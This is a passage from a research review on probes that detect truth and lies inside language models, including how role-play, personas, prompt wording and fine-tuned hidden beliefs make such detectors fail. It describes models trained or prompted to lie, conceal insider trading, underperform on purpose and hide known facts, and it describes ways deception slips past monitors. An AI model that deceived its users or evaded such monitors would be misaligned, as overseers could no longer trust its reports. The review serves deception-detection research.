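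In these examples, only the false answer follows the instruction, and the models give it more than 99% of the probability. Compliance and likelihood therefore conflict with truth in part of the training data, much as the prescribed answer did when Jayabahu trained on both allies and rivals.

The resulting probe scored 0.976 under a shared persona on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. On Llama, the forced-opposite examples account for only part of the improvement. Moving the original plain-facts probe's reading position from the last word of the statement to the end-of-message token raised its score from 0.607 to 0.898. Presenting the statements in a chat made little difference, and adding forced-opposite questions raised the score from 0.885 to 0.976. These questions made a much larger difference on Gemma 4, where the chat version without them scored only 0.215.

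The shared-persona result is the strongest evidence for the method, because the probe had seen no personas or free-form answers in training. The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are less impressive. The probe had trained on examples that set truth against likelihood and compliance, which prepared it for two of the tests, and von Klinski and colleagues say its success on those two is unsurprising. The third test is a little more informative, because no training example involved a character with a false belief.

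Probes still score lowest on personas from fiction. On Llama, the lowest scores under a shared persona were 0.892 for the *Harry Potter* wizard and 0.894 for a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation, while the conspiracy theorist scored 1.000. On Gemma 3, the wizard scored 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. Some questions may also be less clear-cut than the labels imply, such as when the wizard is asked whether a winged horse is a living animal.

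Lampinen's science-fiction story hardly affected a probe, but that story was over when the question was asked. Here the question is put to a character in the story. This case was harder, as we would expect if the active frame is what matters.

### What the three tests miss

In Gemma 4, the probe that uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests and 1.000 with the original prompts, but only 0.171 under a shared persona. Something other than likelihood, compliance or persona belief, at least as the tests measure them, must have reversed its ranking. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are more confounds to find.

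Framed truth is a good candidate explanation for this kind of inversion, although they don't propose it. From a flat-earther's point of view, saying that the Earth is round is a lie. A model still in that role when it reaches "Did you lie?" should therefore treat the correct answer as dishonest and the false one as sincere. The same probe's performance recovered on Llama when both answers came after the assistant prompt. Nora's case would not reveal the problem if the ordinary arithmetic question had already taken the model out of her frame. A direct test would use the same answer and persona prompt, and ask "Did you lie?" once from the character's perspective and once from the assistant's.

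The wording of an answer can also mislead a probe. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found this with lie detectors built from role-play. Each detector is the average activation while a model plays deceptive characters minus the average while it plays honest ones. They tested the detectors on cases where a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama 3.3 70B, a detector built from an existing set of characters was inverted at one layer, with an AUROC of 0.148.

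Adding characters who pretend not to know things improved the ranking, but mostly because the persona-based directions responded to the wording of a denial rather than to whether the model knew the answer. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. At the middle layer, none of the persona-based directions did better on Llama than random directions could.

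A direction built from the model's knowledge worked better. The team put the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then subtracted one set's average activation from the other's. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. Here too, the improvement came from holding the unwanted feature constant so that the probe could not learn it.

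### Two studies of one model

Sturgeon and colleagues concluded that role-play is shallow, while von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes fail during role-play. Both groups used Llama 3.3 70B, and their results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest.

The studies used different probes, and Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs only on plain factual statements. The closest equivalents in the other study also changed little on Llama when the persona became shared, from 0.628 to 0.607 and from 0.899 to 0.885. The large falls on Llama came from probes trained on instructions to be honest or on questions about the model's own honesty. The agreement between the studies may not extend to other models, because the chat version of the plain-facts probe fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4, which Sturgeon and colleagues did not test.

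The plain-facts probe in von Klinski's study probably scored low more because of the chat format than because of the role-play. It was trained on statements outside any chat and read layer 18. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their own probe the same way and found that, on statements in a chat, it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. The poor performance at the earlier layers also casts some doubt on the results they report from layer 30.

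The studies also differ in who makes the statement. Sturgeon and colleagues put it in the user's message, so the character reads the claim but doesn't assert it. Von Klinski and colleagues took answers that the models had written and put them in the assistant's turn. They object that the earlier design leaves it unclear whether the model would make the statements itself. A character might well treat a user's claim about the aether differently from its own, although Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they scored statements in the assistant's turn.

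The shift in scores and the ranking of true statements above false ones can also disagree without contradiction. If role-play raised every score by 0.3, the average shift would be large but the ranking wouldn't change. If it lowered only the scores of true statements, the shift for false statements would be zero but the ranking could collapse. Sturgeon's study doesn't directly report the relevant comparison, which is between falsehoods the character believes and truths the character rejects, such as continental drift for Darwin. But under prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, rejected truths scored about as high as accepted truths, and accepted truths scored well above believed falsehoods. So the plain-facts probe probably still ranked true statements above false ones on average, as in the other study.

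This may not hold for Open Character Training, which lowered the scores of truths the character would reject by 0.15 more than those of truths the character would accept. Von Klinski and colleagues tested nothing comparable, because all their personas came from a prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues also tested only single questions, so the score of 0.976 applies to a model that has only just received its role. Lampinen and colleagues refitted a probe on opposite-day conversations, which are much like the forced-opposite examples, and it still reversed after the long conversation about chakras. Von Klinski and colleagues leave such gradual changes of role to future work.

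## Lie detectors and what their training contrast teaches them

On the usual definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. Researchers can't observe the belief directly, so von Klinski and colleagues, like Al Zami and colleagues, rely on the model's default belief. Von Klinski's team therefore counts a role-played flat-earther's sincere answers as lies, although few people would say an actor lies when speaking in character. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require the model to hold the contrary belief in the same context as the statement, so a correct answer in another conversation isn't enough.

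On either version, a lie is a mismatch between an assertion and a belief:

| The model asserts that the cup is | The model believes that the cup is | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| blue | red | yes |
| blue | blue | no, even if the cup is red |
| red | blue | yes, unless a lie must also be false |
| red | red | no |

A model lies when its assertion doesn't match its belief. If all four combinations of assertion and belief are equally common, a detector that has only one of them does no better than chance. A linear detector can't compute the exclusive-or of the two, so it depends on the model having already compared them. A truth probe applied to the model's own statement would make this comparison if its score tracked the model's belief. Many lie detectors instead learn from a contrast between honest and dishonest behaviour.

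### One statement under two instructions

The most common contrast is the *instruction pair*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Take a simple statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's reply to two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive".
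3. Save the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, so that they stop at around "The blue whale is the".
4. Train a logistic regression to predict which prompt came before the reply.

The model doesn't lie in these examples, because the experimenters chose its words. The activations also come only from tokens before the statement becomes true or false. Truth would cancel out even if the last tokens were included. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for true statements and another is 1 under the deceptive prompt. A true and a false statement give (1, 0) and (0, 0) under the honest prompt, and (1, 1) and (0, 1) under the deceptive one. The averages for the two prompts differ by (0, 1), which reflects only the instruction.

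Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such a probe captures the intent to deceive. More cautiously, the probe may detect whether the context calls for an honest or a deceptive speaker. This failure would differ from following framed truth, because the probe would detect which frame is active rather than what is true within it. It could flag a true statement by a dishonest character and miss a lie by an assistant that had not been told to lie. Ying and colleagues report that many lie detectors fail on data where a dishonest-person prompt makes true statements unexpected.

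Jayabahu worked out how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied". If both instructions appear equally often, and the deceptive one calls for a lie, then

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of trials on which the model lies under each instruction. In the ally-and-rival game, Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the agreement was 1 and the aliasing was perfect. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives 0.785. Telling the two labels apart again requires trials on which they differ, and an obedient model produces few. Finding 25 takes about 500 trials if the agreement is 0.95, and 2,500 if it is 0.99.

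Jayabahu also inserted replies that gave no value for the secret bit, so none was a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when test and training examples came from the same rounds of the game, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the rounds and the wording of the instructions were new. A probe can therefore score high on the training contrast even when there are no lies to detect.

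A further test measured how well a probe could separate lies from truthful answers among the model's own responses to the deceptive instruction. Only two of the five wordings produced enough lies and enough truthful answers to test, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. Two results are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show no sign of a consistent signal for lying.

### Strong results on strategic deception

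Instruction pairs became popular because they produced good results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in situations where the model deceived spontaneously, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes. In one test, the model acts as a trading bot, trades on inside information against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. Other tests involve deliberately poor performance on safety evaluations and characters with something to hide. Jayabahu gives the AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

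Another headline figure has held up less well. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across responses. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs, which are calculated without a fixed threshold, but it matters in practice because a monitor needs a threshold to decide which responses to flag.

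High AUROCs also don't show whether a probe detects lies or deceptive roles. In the team's role-playing scenarios, as von Klinski and colleagues describe them, a character has an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive. A probe that detected only the deceptive role would do well on such data, but it would also raise false alarms on harmless fiction. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work by Parrack and colleagues that found such false alarms.

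Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The wording of the prompt should matter much less if the probes were isolating a general signal for lying.

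With the original pair, AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. It was 0.984 on a game that explicitly prompts the model to lie, and 0.374 on questions about known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to be dishonest. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is an upper limit because the pairs were chosen using the test results. A single pair chosen in advance reached only 0.721. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained something that separated honest from deceptive responses.

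### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies. As Al Zami and colleagues describe it, the benchmark contains seven datasets with 72,863 lies and honest responses, all written by four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the datasets come from versions of these models that the researchers had fine-tuned to lie.

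The table gives AUROCs for instruction-pair probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The benchmark's own probe uses layer 20, and Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar one at layer 40, the middle of the network. The table omits the seventh dataset, in which a trigger phrase makes a fine-tuned model answer falsely.

| Dataset | What the model does when it lies | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | misstates facts about the world, with encouragement | 0.95 | 0.971 |
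| Convincing game | misrepresents itself, with encouragement | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Insider trading | conceals its use of a tip | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Harm-pressure choice | gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.936 |
| Gender secret | denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.524 |

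At layer 20, the probe works on the three datasets where the scenario encourages lying and fails on the other three, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise contexts that call for deception. The layer-40 results don't fit this explanation, because that probe does well on denials of hazardous knowledge that nobody asked the model to make, and ranks the insider-trading responses in the wrong order. Probes apparently learn different things from the training contrast at different layers, and good performance on one kind of lie doesn't reliably predict performance on another.

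Ranking lies above honest answers is also easier than detecting them at a fixed threshold. The benchmark sets the threshold so that a probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, and at that threshold instruction-pair probes are near chance on most of the datasets. The layer-40 probe has an AUROC of 0.936 on the knowledge reports but flags none of the 139 lies. Kretschmar and colleagues found that the best detector overall was a language model reading the transcripts. It also failed on the knowledge reports, because nothing in the text reveals whether the model being tested knows the answer.

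Some of the apparent failures may come from wrong labels. The harm-pressure datasets use multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check these questions, and it flagged about 30% as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing answer. For Llama's responses in the harm-pressure choice dataset, the checking model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate.

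### Characters in place of instructions

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, propose replacing the single pair of instructions with a varied set of personas. They build on Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis, which suggests that deception in different settings should involve the same deceptive persona.

Llama 3.2 3B answered ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Averaging the activations over a character's answers gives one vector per character. One detector is the average deceptive vector minus the average honest one. The other is a logistic regression trained on a response's position along the three directions in which the character vectors differ most, found with PCA. With only three inputs, the probe is less able to fit quirks of its training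 data.

The first of the three directions cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default assistant close to the honest group. On deception and sycophancy datasets, the three-number probes mostly generalized better to new data than probes on the full activations, though some did worse on data similar to their training data. Results were similar on an 8-billion-parameter model, the largest tested.

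This method tries to detect the frame, which limits what it can catch. Al Zami and colleagues cite a case raised by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which a model deceives its user by switching to an ignorant character. The character really doesn't know the answer, so a detector that looks for a deceptive character would find none.

Al Zami and colleagues tested the method on much larger models. On Llama 3.3 70B, the three-number probe had an average AUROC of 0.639 on datasets it had not trained on, compared with 0.732 for a probe on the full activations. The simple difference between deceptive and honest characters scored 0.832, and adding ten characters who deny, lack or share knowledge raised that to 0.916. The version with the added characters also beat the full-activation probe on Mistral and Gemma but not on Qwen, where it scored 0.453 against 0.559.

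A direction can score highly without representing deception. With the knowledge reports left out, the best detector on Llama was the difference between flatterers and blunt critics, which scored 0.936 although neither group was deceptive. On eight datasets from a public lie-detection competition, an ordinary instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784, compared with 0.705 for the wider cast.

### When a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence

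The knowledge reports separate belief from wording particularly well, because a lie and an honest reply can both read "I do not know the answer" and differ only in whether the model knows it. Directions built from characters mostly respond to the wording of a denial, as noted in the discussion of role-play. The direction built only from the ten added characters flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

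The table below covers only lies and honest denials with the same wording. The two groups of replies answer different questions, so almost any direction may pick up some difference in topic. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also scored 1,000 random directions, and the last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of them exceed.

| Model | Best character-based direction | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
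|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The character-based directions clearly beat the random ones only on Mistral. The *knowledge direction*, built from identical denials after 60 answerable and 60 unanswerable questions, beat the random range on every model except Gemma. The Gemma result rests on 34 lies, matched only by their opening sentence.

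The knowledge direction may reflect something other than what the model knows, because questions nobody can answer differ from questions this model happens not to know. On the fine-tuned models that conceal the user's gender, the direction beat the random range on Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but failed on Mistral (0.440). A layer-40 instruction-pair probe scored 0.779 on Llama's identical denials, which was not clearly different from the knowledge direction's score. The probe had presumably learned more than the instruction, although the difference in questions could also have raised its score.

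### Models with a verified hidden belief

Tests on fine-tuned models assume that the model believes the opposite of what it asserts. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the claim as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For example, one Liars' Bench model is supposed to believe its user is male, but it acted on that belief in only 49% of cases when a question made gender relevant without asking about it.

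They therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and 3.6 27B, that reason in writing before they answer. The models' hidden behaviours include knowing the user's gender, underperforming at maths in English and making up citations. When a user asks one of the gender models to translate a story about a trip to the bakery into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does, but denies it in its answer. The team kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the belief. On new questions, the gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6.

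They compared three detectors on these models and on the original Qwen models, which lied about trivia because a prompt led them to. The first was an instruction-pair probe. The second was a probe that used activations from the model's answer to "Did you lie?". Its training data included both liars who confess and liars who deny lying, so it could not succeed using the answer alone. The third detector used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.

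| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted / trained lies | AUROC, prompted / trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison is unfair to the other detectors because the team had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the test is circular, since researchers must detect a model's contrary belief to prove that it is lying, and so can include only lies that some method can already detect.

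The AUROCs fell less than the balanced accuracies, so part of the problem is that thresholds don't transfer from one kind of text to another. Fine-tuning is not the main cause of the instruction-pair probe's poor performance. When the team gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt, with no fine-tuning, that probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, while the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. The prompt describes a helpful assistant with a policy of denying what it knows, and never mentions dishonesty. A probe that learned to recognise a deceptive speaker would have little to detect there, even though the model asserts something that contradicts its own reasoning.

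On prompted lies, detectors worked better on more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across detectors. Cooney and colleagues still think researchers are far from being able to make high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, but they think a detector could be useful as one of several auditing tools.

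### Deceptive characters without deceptive intent

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question the test cases. They want to detect *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve something. Many tests put the model in a story that gives it a reason to deceive. A model that treats the prompt as a story may not intend to mislead its user, just as an actor who lies on stage isn't trying to fool the audience.

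One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the facility was secure but surrounded the dialogue with narration about the agent's rigid posture and calm expression. MASK would label this reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation, because the reply looks like fiction.

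Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models generally rated most groups of MASK prompts implausible, and all the models except Gemma rated most groups much less plausible than prompts collected from real users. Because the question itself might have made the models suspicious, the team also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the most likely job of each prompt's author. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This is decent evidence that the model can recognise the scenarios as artificial. The team acknowledges that it is weaker evidence that the model does so while playing its role in them.

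A prompt can also change what the model believes. After a MASK prompt, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself correctly. When a prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a different company's model, getting it to drop the claim was very hard. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect, so obedience alone doesn't explain the result. Smith and colleagues think the plain statement probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case answering "I am Qwen" is honest. The convincing game in Liars' Bench, where instruction-pair probes do so well, inspired this experiment.

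A broader target is *known falsehood*, anything the model asserts while believing it false. This avoids having to prove intent, but role-play is still hard to classify. One could count everything in a knowing performance as false, including a character's true statements, or argue that fiction can't be false.

Whether a probe fails by not flagging an answer therefore depends on what it is supposed to detect. If it is supposed to detect an intention to mislead the user, it may be right not to flag the Secret Service reply, and a probe that does flag it may be detecting the character. Von Klinski and colleagues instead want a probe to detect any contradiction of the assistant's default belief, so one that doesn't flag a flat-earther's answer has missed it, whatever the model intended. The gender models give clearer evidence of failure, because their written reasoning contains the belief that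 their answers contradict.

Role-play can explain a probe's failure to separate honest from dishonest MASK replies more easily than it can explain a tendency to score the honest ones as more deceptive. If neither kind of reply involved any deceptive intent, a good deception probe should score them about equally and have an AUROC near 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues measured a lower AUROC of 0.374, so the probe must have been responding to some other difference between the replies.

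## Whether a model has a belief apart from the frames it reads

When a probe scores "the cup is blue" as true while a text is about Anna, the score is wrong only if the probe could have read something else in the model. That could be a view the model holds regardless of which character it is writing for, but researchers disagree about whether language models have such views.

Reality may be a privileged frame. The models that Steele and colleagues tested answer from reality when a question names no frame, and they have a separate router for it. This makes reality special in how a model processes text, but it doesn't show that the model believes anything. "In reality the cup is red" is a sentence in the text, so a model that answers "red" may only be reporting what the narrator asserts. Facts learned in training, such as where Paris is, are better candidates for belief because no narrator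 in the text supplied them. Even then, the model may default to whatever a reliable writer would assert.

### The assistant as one character among many

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot has no view of its own because it is role-playing "all the way down". A base model can continue a text as any of a vast number of characters. A prompt describing a helpful assistant makes some characters more likely but doesn't commit the model to one. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the chatbot may name a different one that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on an object.

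On this view a character can have beliefs, but the system that produces it can't. Shanahan and colleagues still distinguish three kinds of falsehood by how the chatbot behaves. If it is making something up, its answers vary widely when the user regenerates them. If it is playing an honest character but its weights contain wrong information, it repeats the same mistake. If it is playing a deceiver, its answers may also be consistent within one conversation, but they change with what the listener knows. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer, for example, would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

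This account rules out beliefs but not information in the weights, and a truth probe could be used to detect that information. A probe that labels claims as true or false according to the flat-earther the model is playing would then miss information the model could output in another role, whether or not that information counts as the model's belief. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they say it is unclear how far the account holds after further training.

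Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply a similar view to chat-trained models. They suggest that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are wary of attributing beliefs to the model but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right figure. A truth probe could catch the first kind of error, because the correct figure is available somewhere in the model, but not the second.

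*The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed activation vectors for 275 roles in three models. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, the Assistant lies at one end of a direction, close to helpful human professionals, and this direction exists before chat training. This fits the idea that the Assistant is one role among others.

Another result suggests that the Assistant role can affect more than the Assistant's own words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless maths task and a harmful one. In continuing it, the model gave 88% probability to the outcome that led to the maths task and 1% to the other. Across many such prompts, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The experiment concerns preferences, not beliefs, but it shows that chat training can change what a model predicts for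 other speakers.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chat model does. If the model is only a neutral simulator, it has no beliefs of its own for a probe to find. If it has its own goals and plays the Assistant, it might hold beliefs that the Assistant never expresses, even when asked.

### What an accurate probe may be reading

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) set aside whether models have beliefs and asked whether existing probes could measure them. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three late layers. For the last column, the training data included the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements on the other topic.

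| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements, few or none in training | Negated statements, with negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, although its loss was close to zero. At two of the three layers, the probe had learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation, despite the normalisation meant to prevent this.

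Later probes classify negated statements much more accurately because researchers such as Marks and Tegmark included them in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is harder to answer. Researchers can label only statements whose truth value is clear, which excludes debatable ones such as the claim that a higher minimum wage raises unemployment. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with properties such as being commonly believed, accepted by scientists or "believed by person X". More varied data can rule out some of these as the property a probe detects, but not all.

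Framed truth should be one of the easier rivals to rule out, because a researcher can write any number of texts in which Anna is wrong about a cup whose colour is certain. A harder rival is what a well-informed person today would believe, because researchers share most of that person's mistakes.

An accurate probe's output also isn't necessarily the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster predicts prices accurately by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those reversed tips, because he buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, if a non-linear probe worked out actual truth from framed truth and a conflict tag, but the model never made that calculation itself, the probe's output wouldn't be the model's belief.

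A disagreement between a probe and a model's answer also doesn't show that the model believes one thing and outputs another. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In most cases, either the probe or the model's answer was uncertain. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so each used some information that the other missed. Confident disagreements in which the probe was right were common on only one of the three datasets, where the probe also made many errors.

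Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. Like Azaria and Mitchell, they think that tracking what is true could help a model predict text. They consider it largely an empirical question whether models do this.

### Four criteria applied to Anna's cup

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree. The table applies them to a probe that follows framed truth perfectly.

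| Criterion | What it requires | Result for a probe of framed truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Scores match the truth on clear statements that the model should get right | Passes on statements with no rival frame, fails when the text turns to Anna |
| Coherence | Scores respect logic and don't change when only the wording does | Passes, because "blue" is true for Anna and "not blue" is false |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across subjects | Passes if it works for cups, cities and numbers alike |
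| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | Passes when the question is about Anna |

Accuracy is the only criterion that exposes the probe's failure without being modified, and it does so only if the test includes conflicting contexts and the experimenter labels them by what is actually true. Someone who thinks the model temporarily believes what Anna believes would label them by her beliefs instead and conclude that the probe works.

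Coherence can't expose the probe, for the same reason that contrast-consistent search can settle on Alice's opinions. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves list "true at world w" among the properties that pass, and the world as Anna sees it is one such world. A stricter version would compare scores over time. According to the standard rule for updating beliefs, after learning E the new probability of a claim should be its old probability given E:

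P₁(red) = P₀(red | E)

Suppose the text has already given both colours, and let E be the fact that it then turns to Anna. E gives the reader no new information about the cup, so P₀(red | E) equals P₀(red), and the probe's score for "the cup is red" should stay the same. If the score falls, the probe isn't tracking a stable belief about the cup. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss such requirements briefly but leave open whether to adopt them.

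Uniformity would be a useful test if it applied to frames as well as subjects. The same direction would then have to separate true statements from false ones whether the text was about Anna, a painting or the real cup.

Steering along the probe's direction, the usual test of whether the model uses that direction, also can't show that the probe tracks framed truth rather than actual truth, because the model needs framed truth to answer questions about Anna. A better test would be to push "the cup is red" towards false while the text is about Anna, then ask the model both what she would say and what colour a photograph would show. A direction for actual truth should change the answer about the photograph, and one for Anna's view should change the answer about Anna. The result might still be ambiguous, because changing the stored colour affected answers in both frames in the experiments by Steele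 and colleagues.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Results were particularly encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays. But a representation of what is true within a frame could produce the same results on statements with no rival frame, so meeting the four criteria doesn't settle whether a probe detects that or the model's own belief.

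### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combined probes with tests of behaviour. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and measured how much each one behaved like something the model had learned in ordinary training. They compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model wrote
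- a direct edit to the weights
- fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages

They then looked for three signs of belief. The first was that the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was that it kept to the claim when challenged, including in a four-turn debate with another model. The third was that a truth probe, trained on unrelated general knowledge, scored the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

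| Method | Used in other tasks | Survives a challenge | False claim looks true to a standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | mostly | often not | mostly |
| Edit to the weights | rarely | no | not consistently |
| Synthetic documents | mostly | mostly | mostly |

Claims that blatantly contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, did worse in general.

The system prompt is the closest of the three to an active frame. It reversed a standard truth probe's classification of most of the claims, and the model also reasoned from those claims. Slocum and colleagues argue that the model didn't believe the prompt, because it often abandoned the claims under pressure. Someone who had used only the probe and the practical tasks would have concluded that it did.

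However, the challenge is also part of the context. One version included a statement that the model had just been trained on something false and an instruction to answer from common sense. A model that then returns to the ordinary fact may be following the latest instruction rather than revealing what it believed all along. But models trained on synthetic documents received the same instruction and mostly kept the false claim, so the test does distinguish claims that depend on a prompt from claims that training has built into the weights.

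Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe, this time on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, then trained the probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the remaining one. Because the training data labelled other implanted falsehoods as false, the probe could learn to tell them from truths, much as Jayabahu's mixed-fit probes learned from labelled lies. It correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were claims about plausible events, implanted through synthetic documents. The probe missed all of these claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events.

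Even if a probe separates implanted falsehoods from truths, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods. The team found that features for hypothetical scenarios pushed the stricter probe's score towards false, so the model may store some implanted claims as suppositions, which would be another kind of frame. But the probe also responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

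Even the fine-tuned models weren't consistent. One used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text. There may be no single answer to what that model believes about gravity. More generally, Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that current models' behaviour doesn't determine what they believe.

### Default belief as a working definition

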